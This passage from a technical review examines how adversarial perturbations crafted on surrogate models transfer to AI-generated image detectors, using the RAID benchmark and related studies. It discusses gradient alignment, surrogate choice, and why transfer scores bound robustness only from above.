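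The Wang detector's apparent robustness depends heavily on the attack. Under PGD at 8/255, it appears to be the second most resistant of the seven detectors, behind Cavia, but under CWA it drops to fifth. Its ASR of 93.7% is close to the 99.1% that the Corvi detector achieved alone. This may be because plain averaging had diluted Corvi's contribution, though Eddoubi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

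On the Ojha detector, CWA's ASR falls from 90.6% to 87.5% and then to 70.9% as the budget grows. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 32/255, so the drop must come from a worse search rather than a more robust detector. A likely cause is the step size, which Eddoubi and colleagues tuned for PGD and then reused for CWA. From the CWA results at 32/255 alone, a reader would conclude that the Ojha detector was the most resistant of all.

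A tester can solve both problems by running all three splits and keeping the lowest AUROC found at the stated budget or any smaller one, because worst-case robustness is a minimum. By that rule, the Ojha detector's ASR at 32/255 is at least 90.6%, and Cavia is again the most resistant, at 74.1%. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend reporting results at 16/255 and 32/255, where the algorithms differ less on average. Skipping the CWA split at 16/255 would still be a mistake, because it adds more than 20 points to the Wang detector's ASR there.

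### Whether elaborate attacks are worth it

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with RAID, compared attacks that use a group of surrogates against ordinary image classifiers. Its 17 settings varied the surrogates and included targets with defences. According to Eddoubi and colleagues' summary, simply averaging the surrogates' losses worked as well as or better than more elaborate methods, including CWA.

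Some of the attacks in that comparison also query the target and use its outputs to adjust the weight of each surrogate. Brau and colleagues found that this never improved on the plain average. Querying the target only to check whether an attack had succeeded worked better. A fixed set of images can't be adjusted to the target, so the finding suggests that it loses nothing by weighting the surrogates equally.

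RAID's comparison is consistent with TransferBench at 32/255, where the three averages are within 1.2 points of each other, but not at 8/255. The RAID figures are more relevant to someone testing image detectors because they come from image detectors. However, they cover only one pool of seven detectors and one set of step sizes, and CWA's behaviour on the Ojha detector suggests that other step sizes could change the order again.

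Brau and colleagues found that attack success depends mostly on which surrogates the attacker has. Surrogates from the target's own family give high success rates, and mixing families lowers them sharply. RAID's results fit this finding. At 8/255, the Wang detector's ASR ranges from 53.8% to 93.7% across algorithms and from 2.4% to 99.1% across surrogates, with five of the six surrogates leaving it under 4%. Brau and colleagues also report that eight earlier attack papers used from 3 to 20 surrogates, so a new method with 20 could easily beat an old one with 3 without being better.

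### How unevenly researchers have compared transfer attacks

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, found many comparisons of this kind. They reimplemented more than 30 transfer attacks and tested them on 25 image classifiers at a budget of 8/255. They measured the accuracy the classifiers kept under attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

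Three of the methods averaged gradients over many altered copies of the image in each round, but their inventors credited other ideas for the improvement. When Li and colleagues gave a simple baseline the same alterations and number of gradient computations, it outperformed the methods.

NAA, a method that attacks the surrogate's inner layers, helped when combined with a basic optimizer but not with a stronger one. With the basic optimizer, it appeared to be the best method of its class, lowering the targets' average accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7%. Li and colleagues then tried a stronger optimizer, which lowered accuracy to 42.4% alone and 42.6% with NAA.

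The choice of targets matters just as much. Perturbations from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, reduced the accuracy of VGG-19, another convolutional network, to 2.7%, while those from ViT-B, a newer type of network called a transformer, reduced it to 28.3%. But ViT-B was the better surrogate across nine targets of several types, reducing their average accuracy to 28.8%, compared with 32.0% for ResNet-50. A researcher who tested only on older convolutional networks, as many papers did, would have chosen ResNet-50.

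Other researchers report similar problems. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue that most black-box attacks had been tested only against weak defences and that earlier conclusions do not hold against stronger ones. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), which reviews hundreds of papers, finds that there is still no standard framework for comparing transfer attacks. RAID avoids part of the problem by using the same surrogates, images and budgets for all three algorithms.

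These benchmarks also suggest that a stronger optimizer could make RAID's images more damaging. The one Li and colleagues used is still an iterated gradient attack, but it adds momentum and randomly alters the image before each gradient computation by adding noise, shifting and resizing the picture, and dropping patches of the perturbation. RAID's PGD does none of this. Eddoubi and colleagues expect perturbations designed to survive image transformations to transfer less well to new detectors, but on ordinary classifiers, random transformations during the attack improved transfer. Detectors could differ from classifiers because some depend on fine pixel patterns that resizing destroys. A leave-one-out run with the same seven detectors would show whether they do.

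## Why an attack on one detector works on another

Random noise degrades RAID's detectors far less than a computed perturbation of the same size. A perturbation that transfers must therefore move the input in a particular direction that raises the target's loss, even though the attacker found that direction on a different model. The size of the increase depends on how steeply the target's loss changes with the input and how closely the two models' gradients align.

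### One step on the surrogate

Let gₜ and gₛ be the gradients of the target's loss and the surrogate's loss at the same image. A small change δ to the image raises the target's loss by about δ · gₜ, which is the change in each pixel value times the target's gradient there, summed over the image.

An attacker who has gₜ gets the most out of a budget ε by moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient. The loss then rises by ε‖gₜ‖₁, where ‖gₜ‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. An attacker who has only the surrogate must use the signs of gₛ, and the target's loss rises by ε gₜ · sign(gₛ). Dividing the second rise by the first gives a measure of gradient alignment:

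A = gₜ · sign(gₛ) / ‖gₜ‖₁

The ratio is 1 when all the signs agree and close to 0 when the surrogate's signs are random. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gave this argument for budgets measured by Euclidean length, where the ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

Suppose an image has only three pixel values and the target's gradient is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), so that ‖gₜ‖₁ is 1.0. The surrogate's signs are (+, −, −), so the third is wrong. The transferred step raises the target's loss by ε × (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2), or 0.6ε, while the best possible step raises it by 1.0ε, so the alignment is 0.6. If the surrogate had been wrong about the first value instead, the loss would not have risen at all, because a wrong sign reduces the rise most where the target's gradient is large.

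In an actual image, a modest alignment is enough for the attack to transfer. In the earlier example, the detector's gradient has an average magnitude of 0.0005 over 196,608 values, so ‖gₜ‖₁ is about 98. At a budget of 16/255, a perfectly aligned step would add about 6.2 to the detector's loss. A step with an alignment of 0.2 would add about 1.2, which would lower a fake image's score from 0.87 to about 0.25. An alignment of 0.2 requires the surrogate's signs to be right for pixel values that make up 60% of ‖gₜ‖₁, compared with about 50% for random signs.

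Unlike a cosine, A can change when the surrogate and target swap roles. Suppose the surrogate's gradient in the three-value example is (0.1, −0.1, −0.8). Its signs are the ones used above, so an attack built on the surrogate transfers to the target with an alignment of 0.6. An attack built on the target uses the signs (+, −, +) and changes the surrogate's loss by ε × (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.8), or −0.6ε, which makes the surrogate more accurate.

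### Vulnerability and likeness in one number

The rise in loss under a transfer attack equals ε × ‖gₜ‖₁ × A. The product of the first two factors is the rise that a direct attack on the target would cause, and A measures how similar the target is to the surrogate. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical detectors.

| Detector | ‖gₜ‖₁ | Alignment | Rise under direct attack | Rise under transfer attack |
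|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.00ε | 0.60ε |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.00ε | 0.10ε |
| R | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30ε | 0.27ε |

P and Q are equally vulnerable, but the transfer attack does six times as much damage to P. R is much less vulnerable than Q but does worse in the transfer test. A reader could not tell from the last column alone which detector is the most robust.

In RAID, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked the Wang and Ojha detectors directly at 16/255, and both fell to an AUROC of 0.00. Perturbations computed on the Corvi detector had an attack success rate of 99.3% on Wang but 9.9% on Ojha.

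A tester could separate the two factors by measuring the alignment, which Demontis and colleagues note is very fast because it doesn't require running an attack. But the measurement requires the target's gradients, and a tester who has those can attack the target directly.

### Where the linear account stops holding

The formula is exact only if the loss is linear in the pixel values. Otherwise, the error is at most ½σ‖δ‖², where σ is the largest curvature in the region the attack explores and ‖δ‖ is the perturbation's Euclidean length. If all d pixel values move by ε, this bound is ½σdε², which grows with the square of ε, while the linear gain grows only in proportion to ε. For an image of 196,608 values and ε = 16/255, the bound is about 387σ, so the estimated gain of 6.2 is reliable only if σ is far below 0.016. Demontis and colleagues expect the approximation to hold for larger changes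 when training has kept the model simple and its loss nearly flat.

PGD also takes many steps, and if either detector's gradient changes direction quickly along the way, alignment at the original image is a poor predictor of alignment at later steps.

Some of RAID's results contradict the linear account. Under that account, doubling the budget would double the rise in loss, but perturbations computed on the Koutlis detector had an ASR of 77.6% on Ojha at 16/255 and only 75.4% at 32/255. Nor could a transfer attack beat a direct one, because A is never more than 1. Yet at 32/255, perturbations computed on the CLIP version of DRCT had an ASR of 98.7% on Koutlis, compared with 91.6% for the direct attack. Demontis and colleagues also saw transfer attacks beat direct ones when the attacks were on training data. Their explanation is that a direct search can stop at a poor local peak in the loss,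 and a smoother surrogate can lead the search past it.

### Testing the account on small classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested their theory on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained a simple and a complex version of each of six kinds of classifier, from linear models to neural networks. They trained the surrogates and the targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker never queried a target.

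Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations. Transfer attacks between them also caused error closer to that of a direct attack, as the ratio predicts. Both correlations were statistically significant.

The size of the target's gradient was a less reliable guide to its vulnerability. Within each kind of classifier, the simple version had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better. This pattern did not hold across kinds, since the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. The formula gives the rise in loss, but a verdict changes only when that rise is large enough to move the input across the threshold, and the rise needed differs between models.

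The third influence they studied was how much a surrogate's loss changes when it is retrained on a fresh sample of the same data. A complex model's loss has many local peaks whose positions depend on the sample, so a perturbation that climbs one of them may not raise the target's loss. Attacks built on simple surrogates transferred better on average, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. The main results also held for Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to a program, up to 30 out of 5,000.

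A random forest has no gradient. It combines the votes of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests. On the digits, attacks computed on other models fooled it easily. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by testing whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On malware, the forests were much harder to fool, because an attack that changes few features seldom affects every tree. So a transfer test can reveal weaknesses in a detector that PGD can't attack, although the derivation above doesn't apply to such a detector.

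### Smooth surrogates and similar ones

A smooth surrogate is a better one only if its gradients still resemble the target's. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied this conflict. They measure smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss, averaged over inputs, and similarity by the cosine between gradients. They prove a lower bound on the probability that a perturbation fools both models, which has roughly the form

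C − k√(1 − S),

where C and k are positive and S is the lowest gradient similarity on any input. The bound also rises as the surrogate becomes smoother. Because S is a worst case over all inputs, the bound is likely to be too loose to predict a success rate, and its main use is to pick out which properties of a surrogate matter.

In adversarial training, a model learns from adversarial examples made during its own training. With a small budget, this produces better surrogates than ordinary training does, but a large budget makes them worse. Zhang and colleagues started from this odd result and found that smoothness improves quickly at small budgets and then levels off, while similarity to ordinary targets keeps falling. They suggest that similarity falls because adversarial examples don't look like natural data, so the surrogate learns from a different distribution than the target did.

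To check this, they changed the training data in other ways. One method, CutMix, pastes part of one training picture into another. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, perturbations from an ordinary surrogate fooled a ResNet-50 on 54.3% of images at a budget of 4/255. With a surrogate trained using heavy CutMix, the rate fell to 13.5%. All four methods they tried lowered gradient similarity and nearly always reduced transfer. The best surrogates, which reached 83.1%, were trained on unaltered data and smoothed directly, by penalizing the model's sensitivity to the input and steering training towards flat minima.

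### Transfer between RAID's seven detectors

Eddoubi and colleagues computed perturbations on one RAID detector at a time and applied them to the other six. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each row is a surrogate, the detector used to compute the perturbations, and each column is a target. The diagonal shows direct attacks, where the surrogate and target are the same detector.

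| Surrogate | Wang | Corvi | DRCT (ConvNeXt) | Cavia | DRCT (CLIP) | Ojha | Koutlis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 100.0 | 93.3 | 65.9 | 56.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 35.2 |
| Corvi | 99.3 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 59.4 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 41.4 |
| DRCT (ConvNeXt) | 3.6 | 7.7 | 96.9 | 34.5 | 17.0 | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| Cavia | 4.2 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 18.5 |
| DRCT (CLIP) | 4.3 | 3.6 | 46.3 | 27.8 | 100.0 | 91.6 | 95.4 |
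| Ojha | 5.5 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 28.6 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Koutlis | 3.8 | 4.4 | 52.4 | 31.8 | 89.3 | 77.6 | 93.7 |

Adversarial examples made against any one of the three CLIP-based detectors also fool the other two, with an attack success rate of at least 77.6%. The same examples succeed at most 5.5% of the time against Wang and Corvi, the two ordinary ResNet-50 detectors. Examples made against either Wang or Corvi almost always fool the other.

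Shared training data can't explain this pattern. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained the Ojha detector on the same data as Wang and Corvi, yet attacks hardly transfer between Ojha and either of them. Perturbations made against Ojha work very well on Koutlis and the CLIP version of DRCT, although both were trained on different data.

The chain rule suggests why a common backbone matters so much for transfer. If a detector applies a linear classifier with weights w to the output of a fixed network, its gradient is Jᵀw, where the matrix J describes how the network's output responds to each pixel. Two detectors on the same network share J and differ only in w. A pixel change must therefore alter the network's output to affect either detector, and changes that the network amplifies can affect both.

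Transfer success can also depend on the direction of the attack. Perturbations crafted on Corvi have an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.8% on the ConvNeXt version of DRCT, but the reverse attack has an ASR of only 7.7%. The cosine similarity between the two detectors' gradients is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the gap alone. The sign-based ratio and the size of the target's gradient can both differ by direction, but the published results don't show which is responsible.

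Cavia's results look different from those of the other detectors. Attacks made on the ConvNeXt version of DRCT and the three CLIP-based detectors succeed at most 7.7% of the time against Wang or Corvi, but between 27.8% and 34.5% of the time against Cavia. Cavia judges tiny patches, so any disturbance of the fine texture might reduce its accuracy, whatever the direction of the perturbation. This guess is untested, because Eddoubi and colleagues report their noise control only as an average over the seven detectors.

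Every row has at least one target with an attack success rate of 7.5% or less, so RAID's attack averages the loss over several surrogates.

### CLIP and convolutional detectors use different frequencies

RAID's detectors differ in training data as well as design. In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in training data by training four convolutional and four CLIP-based detectors on the same images. They attacked 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images and measured the share each detector misclassified. Attacks computed for a particular image always succeeded on the detector they were made for. When attacks made for one family were tried on the other, the success rate stayed below 46% at a budget of 8 brightness levels and below 64% at 16.

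De Rosa and colleagues then looked at which spatial frequencies the perturbations used. High frequencies are fine detail, and low frequencies are broad variations in brightness. Perturbations against convolutional detectors had most of their strength at medium to high frequencies, while those against CLIP detectors were concentrated at medium to low ones. A difference like this can reduce the alignment between two detectors' gradients. The inner product of two gradients is the same, up to a constant, whether it is summed over pixels or frequencies. If one gradient is large only at frequencies where the other is small, every term in the sum is small and the cosine is near zero.

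Filtering experiments support the same reading. When De Rosa and colleagues removed the finest detail from images, a CLIP detector did best with a filter that didn't work for a comparable convolutional detector, which still needed some of the detail that the filter removed. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) likewise concludes that CLIP features are largely independent of low-level forensic traces, the faint patterns that a generator leaves in the pixels.

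Among the convolutional detectors, whether the first layer shrinks the image mattered more for transfer than the backbone did. Three detectors keep full resolution in their first layer, and attacks made on one easily fooled the others, although one was a ConvNeXt and two were ResNet-50s. These attacks did not transfer to a fourth detector, a ResNet-50 that shrinks the image in its first layer.

That last result is hard to reconcile with RAID. The Wang detector also shrinks the image at the start and Corvi doesn't, yet Corvi's perturbations have an ASR of 99.3% on Wang. The difference in metrics can't explain this, since a detector whose ranking is almost fully reversed misclassifies about half or more of a balanced set at any threshold. The perturbation budget doesn't explain it either, because De Rosa and colleagues also attacked at 16 brightness levels and saw only minor differences. The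 two studies used different training images, which may determine how much a detector of either design relies on fine detail.

De Rosa and colleagues also separated attacks that make fakes look real from attacks that make real images look fake. Perturbations made on CLIP detectors could get fakes past convolutional ones. CLIP detectors were weaker against real images altered to look fake, but only with perturbations large enough to visibly distort the picture. An AUROC computed with both classes attacked, as in RAID, combines the two kinds of error, so an operator who mainly fears missed fakes would want separate results.

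### Reconstruction-based detectors

Some detectors pass an image through a generator, or part of one, and measure how well the output matches the input. The errors tend to be smaller for generated images than for real ones. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests three such methods. DIRE compares pixels after a full reconstruction by a diffusion model, LaRE² measures errors in a compressed version of the image, and AEROBLADE uses only the part of the generator that compresses and decompresses images. Setting up each method for four generators gave twelve detectors, and direct attacks at 8/255 brought the accuracy of all twelve to nearly zero.

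They then varied the generator behind the training data while keeping the method fixed, and the attacks transferred in almost every case. Attacks also transferred when they kept the training data and changed the method. When they varied both, average accuracy was between 49% and 52% for every pair of methods. These averages include all sixteen pairings of generators, four of which had matching training data.

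The 50% accuracy is weaker support than it first appears for the idea that detectors using the same kind of evidence share their weaknesses. The target detectors scored 50% because they put every image, real or fake, into one class. Aligned gradients would raise the loss on both classes and push accuracy well below 50%, as the direct attacks did. Here the perturbation seems to have overwhelmed the reconstruction error. For DIRE, it changed the measured error by about 90% of the error's own size. Testing the same detectors on images with random noise of equal strength would show how much of the accuracy loss requires a computed attack.

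A detector with 50% accuracy may still be able to tell real images from fakes. If every score moves above the threshold but every fake still scores higher than every real image, accuracy is 50% and AUROC is 1. An accuracy of 50% therefore doesn't prove Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that a detector can no longer tell the classes apart, and their figures can't be compared with RAID's.

### Do robust surrogates transfer better?

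The work on smoothness suggests that a somewhat robust model should make a good surrogate, and Djilani and colleagues also report gains from robust surrogates. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested this with nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. They call a model defended if its makers trained or equipped it to withstand adversarial examples. The table gives the average rise in error, in percentage points, with a moderately robust defended surrogate.

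| Dataset | Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Attacks transfer better when the surrogate matches the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the most damaging attack from an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the most damaging one from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2. Most earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, so they made defended models look safer than they are.

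One attack, LGV, is an exception. It continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, and Fenaux and colleagues believe this weakens the defence. With a defended surrogate, LGV still raised the error rate of undefended CIFAR-10 models to 91.9%. Without LGV, the 20.9 in the table would be 12.7.

Fenaux and colleagues next tested whether attacks transfer better from more robust defended surrogates. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used those ten as surrogates against all the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the success of its perturbations was between −0.5 and 0.5. They concluded that a surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor in transfer.

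Ten surrogates are too few to support that conclusion. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. A correlation coefficient also measures only a straight-line trend. Zhang and colleagues found that transfer first rises and then falls as adversarial training gets stronger, which could leave the coefficient near zero. The two studies don't contradict each other, since Zhang and colleagues mainly attacked ordinary targets and the ten surrogates were tried only on defended ones.

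These targets all classify everyday objects, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to detectors. Still, the effect of matching is large enough to matter for RAID. None of its seven surrogates withstands a direct attack, so a detector trained on adversarial examples would be a mismatched target, and the mismatch could account for part of any good score. One could measure how much by adding one or two adversarially trained detectors to the surrogate pool.

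## What a good or bad transfer score proves

A detector may do well on a transfer test because it is robust, or only because it differs from the surrogates. A bad score is easier to interpret because the ready-made images that fool the detector are within the budget, so its worst-case performance can't be better than the test result.

### Why a transfer score is an upper limit

Suppose someone makes a test image by adding a fixed change d to a picture x, and d is within the budget. For any loss L,

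L(f(x + d), y) ≤ max L(f(x + δ), y), taken over every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

because d is one of the changes included in the maximum. The inequality holds for every image, so it also holds for the average over a test set.

Accuracy is a special case where the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. An image counts as correct in the worst case only if the detector is right under every permitted change, including d. So if a detector is right on 60% of the ready-made images, its worst-case accuracy on those images is at most 60%.

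The proof holds however d was made, even if it is random noise or no change at all, so clean accuracy is also an upper limit on robust accuracy, though usually a loose one. Better surrogates and closer gradient alignment only bring the limit nearer to the true value.

The limit applies to the true worst case, which a particular direct attack may not reach. A few of RAID's transfer attacks could therefore do more damage than direct ones without contradicting the inequality.

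### The same argument for AUROC

AUROC compares images with each other, so it needs a separate proof. *AdAUC* (2022), which covers training classifiers to keep a high AUROC under attack, treats it as a sum over pairs of one positive and one negative example. For n fake images xᵢ and k real images zⱼ,

AUROC = (1/nk) · Σ [f(xᵢ) > f(zⱼ)],

where the bracket is 1 if the fake scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and ½ if the two scores are equal.

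Let m(xᵢ) be the lowest score that any permitted change can give the fake, and M(zⱼ) the highest score that any permitted change can give the real image. If a pair is still in the right order in the worst case, then m(xᵢ) > M(zⱼ). With fixed changes dᵢ and eⱼ from a ready-made set,

f(xᵢ + dᵢ) ≥ m(xᵢ) > M(zⱼ) ≥ f(zⱼ + eⱼ),

so the pair is also in the right order in the transfer test. By the same reasoning, a pair that is tied in the worst case is either tied or in the right order in the transfer test. No pair scores lower in the transfer test than in the worst case, so the AUROC can't be lower either. The table shows this with invented scores.

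| Image | Clean score | Score in the transfer test | Worst possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fake 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Real 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Real 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Only the pair of Fake 1 and Real 2 survives the worst case, and it is one of the three pairs that survive the transfer test.

Testers can also use the proof to tighten the limit. They can take each fake's lowest score and each real image's highest score over all attacked copies within the chosen budget, then compute one AUROC from those scores instead of keeping the lowest AUROC among RAID's splits. The result is still a valid upper limit, and it is never higher than any single split's AUROC. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) also keeps the worst result for each image across several attacks.

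The inequality is exact for the images in the test, but applying it to other images of the same kind requires allowing for sampling error. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.013 with 1,000 real and 1,000 fake images, and about 0.058 with 50 of each.

### What a lower limit would take

To prove that a detector is robust, a tester needs a lower bound on its performance under attack. Researchers have computed such bounds for detectors of out-of-distribution images, which are images unlike those a classifier learned from. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) defines the worst-case AUC as the lowest AUC an attacker can cause by altering each out-of-distribution image separately. Unlike in RAID, the attacker does not alter images from the other class, the in-distribution images. Computing the worst-case AUC exactly is infeasible.

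*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* gives an upper and a lower limit on a detector's true worst-case AUC. The upper limit, the "adversarial AUC", comes from running attacks. The lower limit, the "guaranteed AUC", comes from passing the whole range of permitted pixel values through the network, layer by layer, to find a score that no permitted change can exceed. According to the paper, some of its adversarial AUCs may still be too high, even after considerable work on attacks designed for these detectors.

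Such guarantees are hard to get for the detectors and budgets in RAID. The 2021 paper used a budget of 0.01, about a sixth of 16/255. Carlini and colleagues point out that most proof methods need a network designed for them, and that a proof covers only the images checked.

### Bound, ranking and estimate

Suppose a detector gets an AUROC of 0.80 on a transfer test and a second detector gets 0.60. A reader could draw three conclusions:

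- The first detector's worst-case AUROC is at most 0.80 (a bound).
- The first detector is more robust than the second (a ranking).
- The first detector's worst-case AUROC is about 0.80 (an estimate).

The transfer score is T = W + G, where W is the worst-case value and G is the gap between T and W. (Uesato and colleagues call such a gap, measured in loss, the model's "obscurity" to the attack.) The bound follows from the inequality alone, which says that G is never negative, but the other conclusions need further assumptions about G.

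A ranking needs the gaps to be similar. Detector A is more robust than detector B only if

T_A − T_B > G_A − G_B.

Suppose detector A has a transfer score of 0.80 and a worst-case score of 0.10, a gap of 0.70, while detector B scores 0.60 and 0.50, a gap of 0.10. The transfer test ranks A above B, even though B is more robust in the worst case. The gaps are most likely to be similar when the detectors resemble the surrogates about equally, which RAID can't ensure for new detectors. A detector built on CLIP has the same type of backbone as three of the surrogates, while one built on another network may share its type with none. The ranking can also depend on the attack. The Wang detector dropped from second place to fifth when CWA replaced PGD, although the detectors stayed the same.

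To estimate W from a transfer score, a tester needs to know the gap between them. The gap can be large as long as it is consistent, because the tester can then subtract it. Measuring it would mean running both transfer tests and strong direct attacks on many detectors, then arguing that the new detector resembles them. Even a direct attack gives only an upper limit on W, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

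### How the claim for RAID changed

In the third version of their paper, from 2025, Eddoubi and colleagues claimed that RAID gives an "approximate yet still reliable estimate" of a detector's adversarial robustness. In the current version they call the test a "one-directional (necessary, not sufficient) screen", meaning that a robust detector must pass it but passing doesn't prove robustness. They no longer call the result a reliable estimate, although an appendix still describes the attack as giving an "approximate estimation" of worst-case robustness.

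In the 2025 version, Eddoubi and colleagues supported their claim with leave-one-out attacks, which they said could reduce performance to levels similar to those of a white-box attack. At 16/255, the Wang detector's AUROC was 0.62 under the leave-one-out attack and 0.50 under a direct attack, a gap of 0.12. In the current version, the figures are 0.26 and 0.00, so the gap has more than doubled.

The direct attacks in the 2025 version were a poor baseline. They left six of the seven detectors with an AUROC of exactly 0.50 and an F1 score of 0, so those detectors caught no fakes. One would expect these results if the attack made each detector label every image "real" and the AUROC was computed from those labels instead of the detector's scores. At 32/255, the Cavia detector had an AUROC of 0.50 under direct attack but only 0.33 under the leave-one-out attack. By the inequality, its worst-case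 AUROC was at most 0.33, so the direct attack had not found the worst case.

A fixed set of images supports only the narrower claim. This agrees with Carlini and colleagues, who write that withstanding attacks not adapted to a defence is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that evaluations using only such attacks have very limited value.

### Clean performance and the noise control

A low transfer score always sets an upper limit on a detector's worst-case performance, but the attack may not have caused the low score. For example, the published Wang detector would score badly on RAID's attacked images, but it already ranked the clean ones worse than chance. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results on both the clean and the attacked images. Both sets contain the same pictures, so any difference in the results must come from the perturbation.

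The perturbation can also hurt detection simply by degrading the image. Eddoubi and colleagues ran a control with Gaussian noise of the same maximum size and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.8 to 15.9%, depending on the budget. The attack did several times as much damage, so ordinary degradation can explain only a small part of the average fall in detector performance.

These figures are averages over the seven detectors, though, so one detector could have lost much more than the average. For example, the average would be 15.9% if one detector lost 75% of its AUROC and the other six lost about 6% each. A tester therefore can't attribute a 15% fall to the attack without measuring the effect of noise on the same detector.

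The AUROC of three detectors outside the pool fell by 12.6 to 14.7% on RAID's images at 16/255. These drops are within the range that noise alone caused in the pool, and Eddoubi and colleagues report no noise control for these three detectors. The drops may come from a weak transfer attack, ordinary sensitivity to noise, or both.

Matching only the maximum size may also make the noise too weak. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the budget ε, clipped at ε, has a root-mean-square size of about 0.48ε. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by ε has a root-mean-square size of ε, about twice as large.

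RAID's users could run a closer control, because the set includes the original images. They can subtract an original from its attacked version to get the perturbation d, then subtract d from the original instead of adding it, clipping any value that leaves the valid range. Apart from the clipping, the new image has a disturbance of the same size and texture, but in the opposite direction. In the linear account of transfer, adding d raises the detector's loss and subtracting it lowers the loss by the same amount. A detector that does equally badly on both versions is probably reacting to the degradation.

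Carlini and colleagues recommend a more thorough random-noise check that tries at least 10,000 patterns on each image. That would take as much computation as AutoAttack, so a user of a quick test could try only a few patterns.

### Is 32/255 a fair budget?

A failing score also means little if it depends on a change no attacker would accept. At 32/255, the attack can turn a mid-grey value of 128 into anything from 96 to 160, so two equal neighbouring pixels can end up 64 levels apart, a quarter of the brightness range.

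At RAID's largest budget, Eddoubi and colleagues measured an average SSIM of 0.47. If an image patch's brightness varies with a standard deviation of 20 levels, adding unrelated noise of plus or minus 32 levels to each pixel gives it an SSIM of about 0.46. The average distortion is therefore like that of noise stronger than the patch's own detail.

Eddoubi and colleagues justify the larger budgets by noting that a perturbation usually has to be bigger to fool a detector it was not computed on. This explains why a transfer test needs 32/255, but it doesn't show that an attacker could use such images. A perturbation that large would risk making viewers suspicious of a synthetic photograph passed off as news.

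A better argument is that many attackers don't need an invisible change. SSIM compares an image with its original, and people scrolling through a social network don't have the original. They may blame the grain on a bad camera or heavy compression. If an attacker only needs to get past an automatic filter, nobody may look closely at the image.

Larger perturbations are also more likely to survive compression. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the leave-one-out ASR averaged 44% over the seven detectors at 8/255, 65% at 16/255 and 75% at 32/255. Eddoubi and colleagues compared compressed attacked images with uncompressed clean images, so these figures overstate the attack's effect if compression alone lowers the AUROC.

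A failure at 8/255 proves that a detector is also vulnerable at 16/255 and 32/255. The reverse doesn't hold, so testers should report the smallest budget at which the detector fails. A failure only at 32/255 is fair evidence against using the detector without human review, but weak evidence that an attacker could fool it with an image that looks normal.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

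The value of a pass depends on how many fragile detectors also pass. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of detectors are robust, meaning their worst-case score is above the pass mark, and that 30% of the others pass the transfer test. By the inequality, every robust detector passes.

Out of 1,000 detectors, 50 are robust and pass. Of the other 950, 285 pass. The probability that a detector is robust, given that it passed, is

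50 / (50 + 285) ≈ 0.15.

A pass has tripled the probability that a detector is robust, but about 85% of the detectors that passed are still fragile. For a detector that passes to be at least as likely robust as fragile, no more than about 5% of the fragile detectors could pass.

Both starting figures are invented. The first is probably low, since all seven of RAID's detectors collapsed under direct attack, but seven detectors are too few for a reliable estimate. The second could vary widely, because a fragile detector is much more likely to pass if it differs from the surrogates.

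Repeating the test helps only if the second result is independent of the first. If a second, independent test also let 30% of fragile detectors through, passing both would raise the probability of robustness to about 37%. RAID's three splits aren't independent, because they all use the same seven surrogates. A detector that passes the PGD split because it differs from those surrogates is more than 30% likely to pass the APGD split for the same reason.

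## How well transfer scores have matched white-box results

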